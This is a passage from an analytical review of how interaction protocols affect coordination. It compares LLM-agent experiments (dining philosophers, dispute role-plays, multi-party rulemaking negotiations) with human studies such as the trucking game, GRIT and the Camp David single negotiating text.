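|---|---|---|
| No talk | 90.0% | 4.4 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 4.2 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 16.7 |
| Five rounds | 5.0% | 16.0 |
| Instruction to predict what neighbours will do | 5.0% | 17.6 |
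| Instruction to wait a turn or two at times | 0% | 8.3 |
| Ordering rule: even-numbered agents start on the right, odd-numbered on the left | 0% | 22.0 |
| Ten agents instead of five, no talk | 10.0% | 33.3 |

One round of messages made almost no difference, with 26 deadlocks in 30 runs instead of 27. Llama 4 Maverick's deadlocks rose from 23 to 28 in 30 runs with one round, though chance could explain the increase. With three rounds, Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 runs, probably because all five agents can announce the same plan in the first round, and they can read one another's plans and adjust only in later rounds. The messages were cheap talk, meaning that they were free to send and not binding. But no agent had anything to gain from lying, and after three rounds the agents did what they had announced 76.2% of the time.

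The number of rounds may not be the only cause, because the prompts also differed. Hasan and BusiReddyGari say the single round takes place before the agents act, but in the prompt they print for it, agents give an action and an optional message in the same reply. In the three- and five-round conditions, each agent answered a separate prompt about what it intended to do and what it wanted its neighbours to do, before any agent could act. For Gemini, this planning question may have mattered more than having three rounds. Running a single round with the planning question would test this.

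Giving agents more information about the past did not reduce deadlock. Agents that could remember the previous three steps deadlocked in 85% of runs, and those that could remember five deadlocked in 90%.

The ordering rule produced the most meals of any five-agent condition and required no extra calls to the model, whereas three rounds of talk required four to five times as many calls. But the rule also divided the meals less evenly than any other condition in the study. Agents working for the group can accept that, but an agent that wanted meals for itself might break the rule. Nothing in the environment would stop it, because the rule was only a paragraph in the agents' instructions.

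The effect of group size is harder to explain. Hasan and BusiReddyGari point out that the state in which everyone holds one fork is harder to reach by chance in a larger group. But if most deadlocks come from the first move and agents choose independently, a 0.9 probability that five agents all reach left implies a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for ten, far above the observed 10%. The model may behave differently when its prompt mentions ten philosophers, or the deadlocks may develop later in the run.

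Hasan and BusiReddyGari show that changing only the interaction rules can move the same model between near-certain deadlock and almost none. Their conclusion that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate goes too far. Under the same protocol, the five models' deadlock rates differed by up to 65 percentage points, and the tests of extra rounds and ordering rules used only the model with the most room for improvement.

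### The trucking game

Around 1960, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss of Bell Telephone Laboratories built a similar bottleneck for people, but gave each player a private profit. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016) describes the original version. Two women each ran an imaginary trucking company, Acme or Bolt, and began with $4. A completed trip earned 60 cents minus one cent for every second it took. The quickest route for both included a stretch of road wide enough for only one truck, which they approached from opposite ends. If they met in the middle, one had to back up. Each could also take a longer road of her own, but she would lose 10 cents on the trip.

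In one condition, neither player could threaten the other. In another, Acme controlled a gate that could block Bolt from the short road. In the third, both players had gates. The roads and payments stayed the same, and the gates added one hostile move to the list M for one or both players, so this was close to a pure test of the protocol effect.

Over 20 trips, pairs without gates made a joint profit of about $2.03, while pairs with one gate lost about $4.06. Pairs with two gates lost about $8.75, more than twice the $4.00 they would have lost if both players had always taken the long road (20 trips × 2 players × a 10-cent loss).

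When only Acme had a gate, it did better than Bolt but earned less than it would have with no gates. Bolt still did better than players did when both sides had gates. Many pairs improved with practice, so some of the losses came from early standoffs.

The obvious compromise is for Acme and Bolt to take turns using the short road first. Nalis, Schütz and Pastukhov (2018), in *The Bamberg Trucking Game*, point out that this depends on trust. A player who gives way on the first trip loses out if the other does not give way on the second. In DPBench's sequential mode, the software enforced the turns, so no agent had to trust another to respect them. A rule that assigned the short road to each company on alternate trips would also remove the truckers' need to trust each other.

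The stakes were fictitious, so participants had little to lose by being stubborn. PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) adds that they were clerical and supervisory workers with no training in negotiation, that delay cost them money, and that the best solution was simpler than in most real disputes. The size of their losses is therefore a poor guide to strikes or wars. These limits matter less when comparing conditions, since they applied both with and without gates.

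Mack (1969), in *Personality, Payoff Information, and Behaviour in a Two-Person Bargaining Game*, tested whether seeing the other side's payoffs helps players find a fair arrangement. Among 96 pairs of students playing a variant of the trucking game, those with full information about each other's payoffs did no better than those with incomplete information.

### Talking to a rival

In *Studies of interpersonal bargaining*, Deutsch and Krauss (1962) tested whether talk would help. They first gave players headsets and let them speak whenever they liked. Joint profits did not differ significantly from those in the silent version, and pairs who talked more did not earn more. Many players said little, and players reported difficulty starting a conversation with a stranger.

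In the next experiment, each player had to say something on every trip, on any subject, and the experimenter reminded those who stayed silent. According to PsyBlog, pairs with one gate then did almost as well as pairs without gates, but pairs with two gates hardly improved. *The Face of Bargaining* reports the same pattern and relates it partly to the players' need to save face. Giving way can look generous after a polite request but weak after a threat.

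Krauss and Deutsch returned to the problem in 1966 and varied the content of the talk. Krauss and Morsella recall in *Communication and Conflict* that a voice channel alone did not materially improve results and sometimes made them worse. Players with the same gates and channel did better when the experimenters coached them to propose terms that would be fair to both sides.

Letting parties talk can do harm because they can make threats as easily as offers. *The Face of Bargaining* and the later experiments concern threats that players could carry out with a gate. *Credible Threats* (2025) gives a theoretical account of how words alone can make a threat more believable. If one party warns that it will punish a move, and believes the other took the warning seriously, it is more frustrated when the other makes the move anyway than it would have been without the warning. It may then prefer to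 punish even if doing so harms its own interests. The warning may deter the move, but if it fails, the dispute is more likely to escalate.

Whether talk helps also depends on why the parties are competing. In *Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games*, Bornstein and Gilula had teams of three discuss a contest, first among themselves and then with a rival team, before each member decided whether to compete. In one game, the only reason to compete was fear that the other team would, and every group chose peace after talking. In the other game, a team could profit by competing while its rival held back, and 78% of players still competed after the same discussions. Talk can reduce fear by revealing the other side's intentions, but it doesn't remove the profit from competing against a team that holds back.

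### A channel and a task

An optional communication channel had little effect in either the trucking game or DPBench. Human players improved when the rules made them talk or the experimenters coached them to make fair proposals, and Gemini improved when it had to state a plan and respond to others before acting. These results, from people and one model, suggest that the structure of the talk matters more than the presence of a channel.

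The reasons probably differ, however. The dining philosophers and the truckers both need to settle who goes first. Almost any order suits the philosophers because they all want the group to eat, but each trucker would rather go first and can punish the other for refusing to give way. The truckers also talked while the clock was running, so a long discussion cost them money, whereas the DPBench agents could finish talking before the next step began. Three rounds of planning before the clock started might help the truckers too, but they would still have an incentive to break any promises they made.

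Requiring players to talk hardly helped when both had gates to block the road, while pairs with no gates made a profit without speaking. Where designers have the choice, removing a hostile move looks more reliable than adding a conversation about it. DPBench has no equivalent of the gate, so it cannot show whether LLM agents would respond the same way.

The trucking game could provide that test. The experimenter would tell each LLM agent to maximise its own profit, then vary the number of gates (none, one or two) and the talk before each trip (none, optional, compulsory or coached), giving twelve conditions. Running them with several models would show whether coached proposals can lead to agreement even when both agents have gates, and whether agents that plan well together for a shared goal still do so when each can gain by breaking the plan.

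## Retaliation spirals and rules that interrupt them

When both players in the trucking game had gates, a player who found the road blocked could block it in return. A series of such replies is a retaliation spiral. It begins when one party makes a hostile move and the other responds in kind, taking the move as a sign of bad intent rather than a mistake or a flash of temper. The first party, which may have thought its original move was justified, takes this response as proof that the other side was hostile all along and replies more harshly.

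*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical case from a role-play experiment. A buyer wants a refund for a $75 basketball jersey that isn't the one ordered. The seller offers $50 and suggests that both sides withdraw their bad reviews. When the buyer mentions having a screenshot of the listing, the seller calls this a lie and threatens to update the bad review. The buyer threatens to post the screenshot, and the seller threatens to report the buyer for fraud. The buyer then threatens to go to the attorney general, and the seller walks away.

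In a simple model, one party can end a retaliation spiral alone. Suppose each of the buyer's replies is *b* times as hostile as the message it answers, and each of the seller's is *s* times as hostile. One full exchange then multiplies the hostility by *b* × *s*. With *b* = 1.2 and *s* = 1.1, the product is 1.32, and hostility more than doubles in three exchanges. If the seller lowers *s* to 0.5, the product is 0.6, and hostility falls to about a fifth in three exchanges, even though the buyer still overreacts to every message. The model leaves out the original grievance, which may keep producing new hostility.

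### Spirals in human disputes

Researchers often sort what people say in disputes by whether it concerns interests (what each side needs), rights (rules and fairness) or power (threats and other coercion). According to *Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power to Resolve Disputes* (Lytle, Brett and Shapiro, 1999), a focus on rights tends to produce a winner and a loser, or a compromise that misses possible gains for both.

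In an earlier study, *Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiation* (1998), the same three researchers, Brett, Shapiro and Lytle, found that negotiations tended to end in extreme, one-sided outcomes when a high share of contentious messages were answered in kind. A spiral can therefore do damage even when the parties sign a deal. The researchers also tested three ways to break a spiral, and all of them worked: replying without hostility, combining a hostile reply with a constructive one, and telling the other party that the exchange is getting nowhere.

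*The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (Friedman, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) looked for spirals in 355 disputes in which eBay users had asked for a mediator from SquareTrade, an online dispute resolution company. The person who filed the complaint wrote an opening comment, and the respondent could read it and reply before the mediator joined. Friedman and colleagues measured the percentage of angry words, such as "hate", in these first comments. The parties settled 42% of the cases.

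Angry filers tended to get angry replies, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation between the filer's anger and settlement was much weaker, at −0.11. Each extra percentage point of angry words from the filer cut the odds of settlement by about 41%, but a full point is a large increase, since the average filer used only 0.28% angry words. The filer's anger had no clear effect on settlement apart from its effect on the respondent's reaction, which fits the idea that anger hinders settlement by provoking an angry reply. A particularly bad transaction could have angered both parties, though Friedman and colleagues found that the link was not explained by the money at stake, the respondent's reputation or a quarrel over ratings.

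Anger did not make settlement less likely when the respondent had a poor reputation on eBay. Friedman and colleagues suggest that these respondents were more willing to back down because they couldn't risk another bad rating, but concede that the respondents may instead have known they were partly to blame. For a respondent with no bad ratings, the paper's coefficients imply that each extra percentage point of angry words cut the odds of settlement by about 60%. Constructive openings tended to draw constructive replies, but the correlation was only 0.16, and just 4% of filers opened constructively.

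The jersey dispute comes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of thousands of role-played disputes between people from over 75 countries. Experts designed the scenario to provoke strong emotions. Rakshit and colleagues analysed 2,025 of these disputes and found that 19% ended in impasse, compared with 3% in an earlier collection of negotiations without a prior quarrel. The impasse rate was 33% in the quarter of disputes with the most self-reported frustration and 6% in the quarter with the least.

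Rakshit and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate the emotions in every message. Buyers usually began angrier than sellers, whether or not the parties reached agreement. In disputes that ended without agreement, sellers responded with anger and both sides grew angrier. In those that ended in agreement, sellers stayed calm and the buyers' anger faded, much as the model predicts for a low *s*. These sellers also showed more compassion at the start, and the buyers returned it.

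Nobody assigned sellers to stay calm, so some may have done so because their buyers were easier to deal with. An experimenter could settle this by instructing a random half of the sellers not to answer anger with anger.

### LLM agents in the same dispute

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 human conversations from KODIS with conversations between LLM agents in the same roles. Four models each produced 250 conversations, with one copy as the buyer and another as the seller. The agents had personality profiles drawn to match the human participants. A classifier scored the anger in each message from 0 to 1, and GPT-4.1 labelled the strategies.

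In the table, mean anger for the models is the human figure plus the reported gap. A strategy gap of 0 would mean that the agents' mix of strategies differed from people's no more than people differed from one another.

| | Mean anger | Strategy gap | Rounds | Walked away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | | 5.5 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.103 | 6.6 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.125 | 8.3 | 18% |
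| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 0.102 | 11.6 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.018 | 7.3 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 came closest to people in how much anger it expressed and how that anger rose and fell, while Claude came closest in its mix of strategies. All four models wrote angrier messages than people did, and their conversations varied less.

Claude's results are the most surprising, because its messages scored highest for anger but it never walked away. Among people, anger and impasse went together. If LLM agents can write furious messages without becoming less willing to settle, anger in their messages would be the wrong thing for a designer to measure. But the anger scores may be unreliable. In one of Claude's conversations, the classifier gave a score of 0.87 to a message in which the buyer thanks the seller for offering to remove a review and politely asks for an apology.

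A follow-up measured spirals more directly. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, counted as competitive any message that used threats, accusations or appeals to rights, and calculated two rates for each speaker:

reciprocity = competitive replies to competitive messages ÷ competitive messages received

escalation = competitive replies to other messages ÷ other messages received

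People answered competitive messages in kind more often than the agents generally did, while the agents returned cooperative messages more consistently than people did. Among the models, GPT-4o mini reacted strongly to competitive messages and escalated readily, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly escalated.

On this evidence, LLM agents look less prone to spirals than people, but that may be because the prompt required them to offer at least one compromise or concession whenever they rejected an offer. That instruction is itself a rule against spirals, and Kwon and colleagues did not test the agents without it. The stakes also matter, since newer models without such an instruction usually held firm or escalated in Payne's nuclear games.

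### Pausing before a reply

The simplest rule against a spiral is a compulsory pause, which requires each party to wait a set time before answering. It changes the turn order, T, but doesn't restrict what the parties can say. When the parties are people, the pause is meant to let their anger subside.

The eBay disputes suggest that being able to wait before replying is not enough to stop a retaliation spiral. The parties wrote to each other at separate times and could have waited before every reply, yet anger still provoked anger. Friedman and colleagues think that people feel less inhibited when they can't see each other, but that having to write out a claim may also make them think about what would settle the dispute. The study did not test a compulsory delay.

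An LLM agent does not calm down with time as a person can. It generates a reply from the text it has received, so an hour's wait changes nothing unless somebody adds to that text. A pause for LLM agents would therefore have to include a task, such as listing innocent explanations for the other side's last message. It could also give the agent's owner time to read the exchange and change the instructions.

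No published experiment appears to have imposed a pause on LLM agents specifically after a hostile message. The nearest test is the private reflection that Elbaum and Panter added to their wargame. Reflection on de-escalation reduced posturing by over 40% and violence by even more, but their agents reflected on every turn, whether or not anyone had provoked them.

### Rephrasing hostile messages

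A mediator or a program can also rewrite a hostile message in neutral language before the other side reads it. This changes V, since the recipient no longer sees exactly what the sender wrote. *LLMediator*, a 2023 system for online disputes between people, uses GPT-4 to do this, on the grounds that inflammatory messages can increase tension and make a friendly settlement less likely. Friedman and colleagues had already suggested that dispute websites hold back the parties' first comments or let a mediator filter them.

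Rephrasing is meant to prevent the first step of the spiral, in which the recipient takes offence. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) summarise earlier research in which a negotiator's anger provoked anger, bad impressions and hostility in the opponent. Better manners seem to spread as well. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, which draws on studies with 17,184 participants in total, reports that when one person's wording shows thoughtful engagement with an opposing view, the other person's tends to as well. It is a separate question whether this still happens when software has supplied the wording.

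When an editor rewrites their messages, the parties have to give up control of their own words, and they may lose information. Suppose a supplier writes, "Pay by Friday or we stop deliveries, you crooks." A careful editor would remove the insult but keep the deadline and the threat, because the buyer needs to know what will happen without a deal. If the editor softened the whole message into a request for prompt payment, the buyer would not take offense at first, but there would be a worse quarrel when deliveries stopped without warning.

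There seems to be no published test of rephrasing between LLM agents. It looks more promising for them than a pause alone, because it changes the text the agent responds to. A simple test would be to stop a jersey dispute at the first hostile message and have the same agent answer it a hundred times in the original wording and a hundred times in a neutral version with the same facts and demands. The difference in the share of competitive replies would be the effect on a single turn. Running both sets of conversations to the end would show whether the effect lasts.

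### Barring threats

Some rules forbid threats altogether. Each party then loses a way to apply pressure, and someone must decide what counts as a threat.

That decision is hard to automate. When Kwon and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label messages in the jersey dispute, it was right about 81% of the time, so a similarly accurate filter would misjudge roughly one message in five. Newer models would probably do better, but some cases are ambiguous even for people. A buyer who mentions the consumer protection bureau may be trying to frighten the seller or honestly describing the next step if the talks fail.

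A ban on threats also leaves the parties able to carry out the harm they would have threatened. The buyer can still go to the bureau, and the seller will now have no warning. Removing the means to do harm, like the gates in the trucking game, is a stronger measure. A ban may also be unfair if one side's only leverage is a credible warning. Lytle and colleagues include guidelines on when and how to use rights and power effectively, and do not advise negotiators to avoid them altogether.

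No published experiment seems to have isolated this rule's effect with LLM agents. Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining protocol has no message type for a threat, but it also changed how agents made offers, and their experiment did not measure escalation. A clean test would let the agents talk freely in both conditions and return threatening messages to the sender in only one.

### Osgood's graduated concessions

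In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the nuclear arms race called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension and then makes a series of small concessions that the other side can verify. It announces each concession in advance, invites a response, and carries out the concession on schedule even if none comes. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the other side attacks, the first side retaliates only at the same level and then resumes its concessions. The first side keeps enough weapons throughout to defend itself.

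GRIT is meant to change how each side interprets the other's actions. An adversary can dismiss one friendly gesture as a trick, but a series of concessions announced in advance and made on schedule is harder to dismiss. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. The Soviet Union made conciliatory moves of its own, and the two countries signed a partial test ban with Britain that August. Both governments already had reasons to want a treaty after the Cuban missile crisis, so the episode is weak evidence that GRIT works.

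Svenn Lindskold tested GRIT in laboratory experiments in the 1970s and 1980s. Participants repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with a program that followed GRIT or another strategy. In this game, each player gains by exploiting the other, but both do badly if both try it. People cooperated more when the program announced a cooperative intention and then acted on it, and GRIT compared well with tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. In a later experiment with 120 people, combining GRIT with tit-for-tat worked no better than GRIT alone.

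In these experiments a program carried out GRIT, so they show how people respond to it but not whether people would keep it up themselves. GRIT requires one party to keep conceding for a while without any reward, which a government or company may find hard to defend to the people it answers to. GRIT is a strategy rather than a protocol, but a designer could build it into the rules by giving the parties a way to announce and verify small concessions, or by requiring both to make them.

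GRIT appears to be untested on LLM agents. They readily returned cooperative messages in the jersey dispute, so they might respond well to it. Getting them to start it could be harder, since no agent in Payne's games made a concession, although his scoring rule would have penalized GRIT. A first experiment could copy Lindskold's design, with a program that follows GRIT on one side and an LLM agent on the other. A second could tell an LLM agent to follow GRIT and count how many unanswered concessions it makes before it gives up.

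## Offer formats, running notes and the single negotiating text

GRIT depends on one party conceding first. When several parties negotiate, they may all wait for someone else to do so. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) found that groups of five LLM agents almost never settled unless each kept its own running notes on the talks.

### Agents that keep their own notes

In Andric's first scenario, a financial regulator, a large bank, an investment bank, a trade association and a public-interest group negotiate limits on banks' trading for their own profit. In a variant, the industry presents a united front. A separate scenario concerns who loses power first in an electricity emergency. One agent acts per turn, and a negotiation lasts at most 15 turns, so each agent gets about three moves. On its turn, an agent can support, oppose, concede, counter or exit, and it adds a short written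 reason. After the last turn, the authority that convened the talks decides whatever is still open.

In the baseline condition, agents read their instructions and the last five turns and then acted. In another condition, Andric switched on the provider's reasoning mode, which lets a model generate private reasoning before it answers. Agents in the notes condition had to rewrite five private fields before each move: their own concessions, the other parties' concessions, the current state of the talks, an assessment of their opponents, and the issues still open.

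| Model | Agreements, baseline | Agreements, reasoning on | Agreements, own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | no such mode | 32 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

The authority decided the outcome in 314 of 315 runs without notes, whereas 141 of 180 runs with notes ended in agreement. When Andric reran DeepSeek without notes but with more room to reason, it reached agreement in two of 45 runs.

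Reasoning changed the agents' behaviour but not the result. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-offer on every turn of all 45 runs. DeepSeek's agents bargained more flexibly, softening their positions in 14 of 15 runs of the electricity scenario. No two of those runs followed the same path, yet all 15 ended without agreement. Andric worries mainly about researchers who use LLM agents to stand in for people. A researcher who checked only whether the agents behaved in varied and plausible ways would approve DeepSeek and miss that its negotiations always ended the same way.

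"Agreement" has a looser meaning here than in the rest of the bargaining literature, because the agents never sign a text. A program looks at the last ten turns and records a compromise if at least three of them were concessions, from at least two different agents, and no agent walked out. It records a consensus only if nearly all of those turns were concessions or support. Of the 141 agreements with notes, 136 were compromises, so some may include a party that was still objecting at the end. The program could also miss agents that had converged while still labelling their moves as counter-offers. Andric checked for this in DeepSeek's 15 electricity runs with reasoning and found that, in the final turns of every run, an agent was still rejecting a core demand.

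### What the notes change

Andric ran about 600 more negotiations, most of them with Gemini, to find out why the notes worked. Agents given as much room to write as the notes took up reached no agreements in 90 runs. Free-form private thinking produced none in 15 runs. Three other notebooks, which also had five fields but covered general matters such as the form of the messages, produced none in 60. Changing the temperature made no difference either.

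In the most surprising control, a program wrote the notes instead of the agents. Before each move, the agents read its summary of how often each party had softened and how many turns remained. All 15 runs failed, and the agents made a counter-offer on all 225 turns. Andric concludes that notes help only if the agent writes them itself.

That conclusion is stronger than the control allows. The ready-made summary lacked an assessment of the opponents and a list of open issues, so it differed from the agent's notes in content as well as authorship. Since no agent softened on any of the 225 turns, the summary must also have shown every time that nobody had given way, which is a reason to hold firm. The control also covers only one model in one scenario. A better control would give an agent the notes that another copy had written at the same point in a successful run. If the agent then settled,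 the content of the notes would matter more than who wrote them.

The form itself may also encourage concessions, because an agent that has to fill in a field called "my concessions" may infer that it should have made some. When Andric removed the vocabulary of concessions from the form, all ten runs still ended in compromise, so that vocabulary alone isn't responsible. But the agents still tracked who had given up what, and that may be enough to have the same effect. Like the reflection prompts in the wargames, the notebook is part of the protocol only if the rules require every agent to keep one.

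### Whether holding out was rational

Andric's agents faced no measured penalty for reaching an impasse. An agent that expects the authority to rule at least partly in its favour may do better by defending its position to the end than by conceding. In that case, an impasse in every negotiation would be the result of sensible strategy rather than a failure.

Andric has three replies. The first relies on simple programs that played the banking scenario in place of the language models. One program conceded more readily as time ran out. In its simplest form, it conceded on turn *t* with probability *t*/15, which is 20% on turn 3 and 80% on turn 12. Groups of this program agreed in 14 of 15 runs. Groups never agreed when their program usually conceded only after someone else had, or when it always made counter-offers. Second, Andric points out that agents set on holding out should produce transcripts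 with little movement, whereas DeepSeek's agents explored options and softened their positions. Third, agents with notes usually settled under the same deadline.

These replies show that the agents could have reached agreement, but not that any of them would have gained by it. The programs conceded because Andric wrote them to. The scenarios assign no payoffs, so nobody can check whether a deal was better for an agent than the authority's ruling. The instructions also gave agents a reason to hold out. The authority would decide open issues "based on positions taken", so an agent that had conceded might expect a worse ruling. The authority was also one of the five negotiators, and it had little reason to compromise over issues it would soon settle alone.

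Researchers could test the objection by assigning payoffs and announcing what the authority would rule. If agents without notes still refused deals that were better for all of them than the ruling, holding out would be a mistake. The programs that waited for someone else to move first suggest one way this could happen. If five agents all reciprocate concessions but none makes the first one, they can all be willing to settle and still fail to reach a deal.

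The notes may also have pushed agents too far towards compromise. The scenarios are based on negotiated rulemaking, a US practice in which people reach full consensus in about a third of cases. Gemini's agents with notes settled almost every time, and Andric does not present them as realistic. The experiment also did not score the terms of the settlements, which would matter to a bank whose agent started conceding once it could keep notes.

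### Free talk and structured offers

In two-party bargaining over goods, by contrast, agents nearly always reach a deal whatever the format. When Albayaydh and Zhao had agents trade two goods, free dialogue led to agreement about 97% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, counting the missed acceptances, and 93.3% of the time for Llama 4 Scout. With structured offers, both models agreed every time. Structured offers therefore added one or two deals in 30. The true gain may be smaller, because Albayaydh and Zhao checked only the Llama 3.1 8B transcripts for missed agreements.

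Adding the rule checker kept agreement at 100% and made the results more consistent. The standard deviation of the share of joint value captured fell from 0.152 to 0.083 for the smaller model, but only from 0.066 to 0.058 for the larger one. The average share hardly changed. A company that runs thousands of negotiations might value the consistency, although the experiment did not measure how much time or money the checks took.

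In a harder task, three agents had to divide five indivisible jobs, each knowing only its own costs, and all three had to accept the same assignment within six rounds. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible assignments, and only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded. Albayaydh and Zhao intended these runs as the free-dialogue condition, but a mistake in their code gave the agents the strict message format, and they used up their quota of model calls before they could run the others. The runs therefore can't show whether structure helps, but they do show that a strict format doesn't guarantee a deal when three parties have to agree on an exact allocation.

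Their auction shows that a format can also produce the right outcome when agents don't behave as its designer intended. Three agents submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 90 to one agent and the next-highest bid is 65. The agent pays 65 whether it bids 90 or 70, so it gains nothing by bidding below its true value and risks losing the item. With both models, the item always went to the agent that valued it most. But Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was truthful in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B's was truthful in only one. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, which was enough to win here, but the lower ones could lose to a closer rival.

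The buyer-seller experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* is much larger and uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low, and the talks last up to ten rounds. The agents exchange formal offers and can add messages in ordinary language. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, they reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available value.

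However, the agents took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational players. If each round of delay multiplies a deal's value by 0.9, a deal in round 3 keeps 81% of its value. With a factor of 0.4, it keeps 16%. After the study's discounts for delay, the agents captured 66.2% of the available value, whereas rational players would have captured 96.4%. These discounts come from the instructions, and a real round takes an LLM agent seconds. Delay would matter more if a manager had to approve each offer.

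The researchers then removed the messages and left only numerical offers. Agreement fell to 96.4% and the share of value captured to 92.8%, and deals took slightly longer, at 3.15 rounds. The division of the gains did not detectably change for most models, but with GPT-5-mini the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. Albayaydh and Zhao instead added formal offers to free talk. Both changes moved the agreement rate by only a few points.

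A high agreement rate can also hide bad deals. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A rule requiring a program to check whether a deal loses money before it becomes binding could make a large difference. Each side would need its own program, because the buyer's profit depends on demand that the seller cannot see.

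Format seems to matter little when two capable agents bargain over a few numbers and both lose the gains from trade if they fail. They have an obvious reason to settle, and they already agree so often that no format could raise the rate much. Format matters more when weak models need a check on what they agree to, or when software has to recognise a deal. Andric's agents had more parties to keep track of, several issues at once and a fallback with no stated cost. They almost never reached agreement until a change in what they wrote to themselves, after which they agreed most of the time. Because Andric's setup differed from the two-agent case in all these ways at once, we can't tell from the comparison which one made the difference.

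### One draft at Camp David

Most of the protocols so far require the parties to make offers, so someone has to concede in front of an opponent. The single negotiating text removes that step by having a mediator keep one draft, which all parties criticise and the mediator revises until they accept or reject it. According to *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, asking the parties to explain how and why the current draft is unacceptable makes use of people's willingness to criticise and reveals the interests behind their objections. In the notation used earlier, the procedure replaces the offers in M with criticisms and a final vote.

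Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text* credits the method to Fisher, a negotiation scholar who co-wrote *Getting to Yes*. Its best-known use was at Camp David in September 1978, where President Carter hosted President Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Begin of Israel. Within a couple of days, according to DocsTeach, Sadat and Begin's talks had turned into heated arguments and the two were no longer speaking. Carter began to carry proposals between them.

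William Quandt, who worked on the Middle East for the National Security Council, recalls in The Cairo Review's *Witnesses of Peace* that Israel's attorney general suggested the Americans write their own draft as a basis for the talks. A team of American experts kept in touch with both delegations and, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, drafted wording to bridge their differences. The two sides accepted the twenty-third draft. The Cairo Review's *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September* explains that because Carter controlled the text, he could keep what both sides had accepted and gradually narrow the remaining differences.

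The single text was only one of the pressures on Sadat and Begin. According to *Symposium Book Club*, a discussion of Lawrence Wright's history of the summit, Carter also set a deadline and threatened both sides with the loss of their relationship with the United States if they did not make concessions. This gave him far more power than a mediator who only revises a draft. The summit shows that a single text can produce an agreement between bitter opponents, but not how much the text contributed.

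Camp David also shows that a mediator who revises a single text until nobody objects can remove the clauses that made the agreement worth having. Quandt says that whenever the Americans added something tangible, Begin refused it and they had to weaken it. Begin also made a promise about halting settlement construction in the West Bank, which Carter took to be a complete freeze. The Americans let both sides sign before they had verified that commitment, which Quandt calls a huge failure.

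### A mediator that changes one clause at a time

In *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) turned the single negotiating text into an algorithm. Each of 100 clauses is either in or out of the contract, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible contracts. The value of one clause to a party depends on which others are in. The mediator starts with a random contract and changes one clause at random. If both parties vote to accept the change, the new version becomes the base for the next proposal. If either rejects it, the mediator goes back to the last version both accepted and tries another change.

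A strict voter accepts a change only if it improves on the last accepted contract. A tolerant voter sometimes accepts a loss, with a probability given in Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, as

P(accept) = min(1, e^(−ΔU/T)).

Here ΔU is the size of the loss and T is a "temperature" (unrelated to turn order) that falls towards zero during the talks, so the voter is flexible at first and almost strict by the end. Engineers call this simulated annealing, after the slow cooling of metal.

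A hypothetical contract with four clauses shows the difference. Each number is the value a clause adds for one party.

| Clause | Supplier | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier builds a warehouse beside the buyer's factory | −3 | +2 |
| Buyer orders only from this supplier | +2 | −3 |
| Supplier sends monthly invoices | +1 | +1 |
| An outside firm inspects every delivery | −1 | −1 |
| Extra value if the contract has both the warehouse and exclusive orders | +4 | +4 |

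The contract starts empty, worth 0 to each side. Strict voters accept monthly invoices, which brings both sides to 1, and reject the inspections. The supplier then rejects the warehouse and the buyer rejects exclusive orders, because each change would take the side rejecting it from 1 to −2. A contract with the warehouse, exclusive orders and monthly invoices is worth 4 to each side, but strict voters cannot reach it because they vote on one change at a time and each of the two changes they still need would, on its own, leave one side worse off.

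With tolerant voters, the supplier may accept the warehouse despite a loss of 3. At a temperature of 3, the probability is e⁻¹, or about 37%. When the mediator then proposes exclusive orders, the supplier goes from −2 to 4 and the buyer from 3 to 4, so both accept. Any further change would leave both worse off. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance that either accepts even a loss of 3 is about 0.25%, so they are likely to keep these terms.

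The supplier risks ending up at −2 if the mediator runs out of proposals just after the warehouse clause. A final vote on the whole contract, as in the human procedure, would let the supplier refuse the contract.

Klein and colleagues' simulations with 100 clauses show how much negotiators can gain and lose through tolerance. The table gives each result as a percentage of the best value attainable.

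| Voters | Joint value | Value to each party |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 86% | 73% and 74% |
| Both tolerant | 98% | 84% and 84% |
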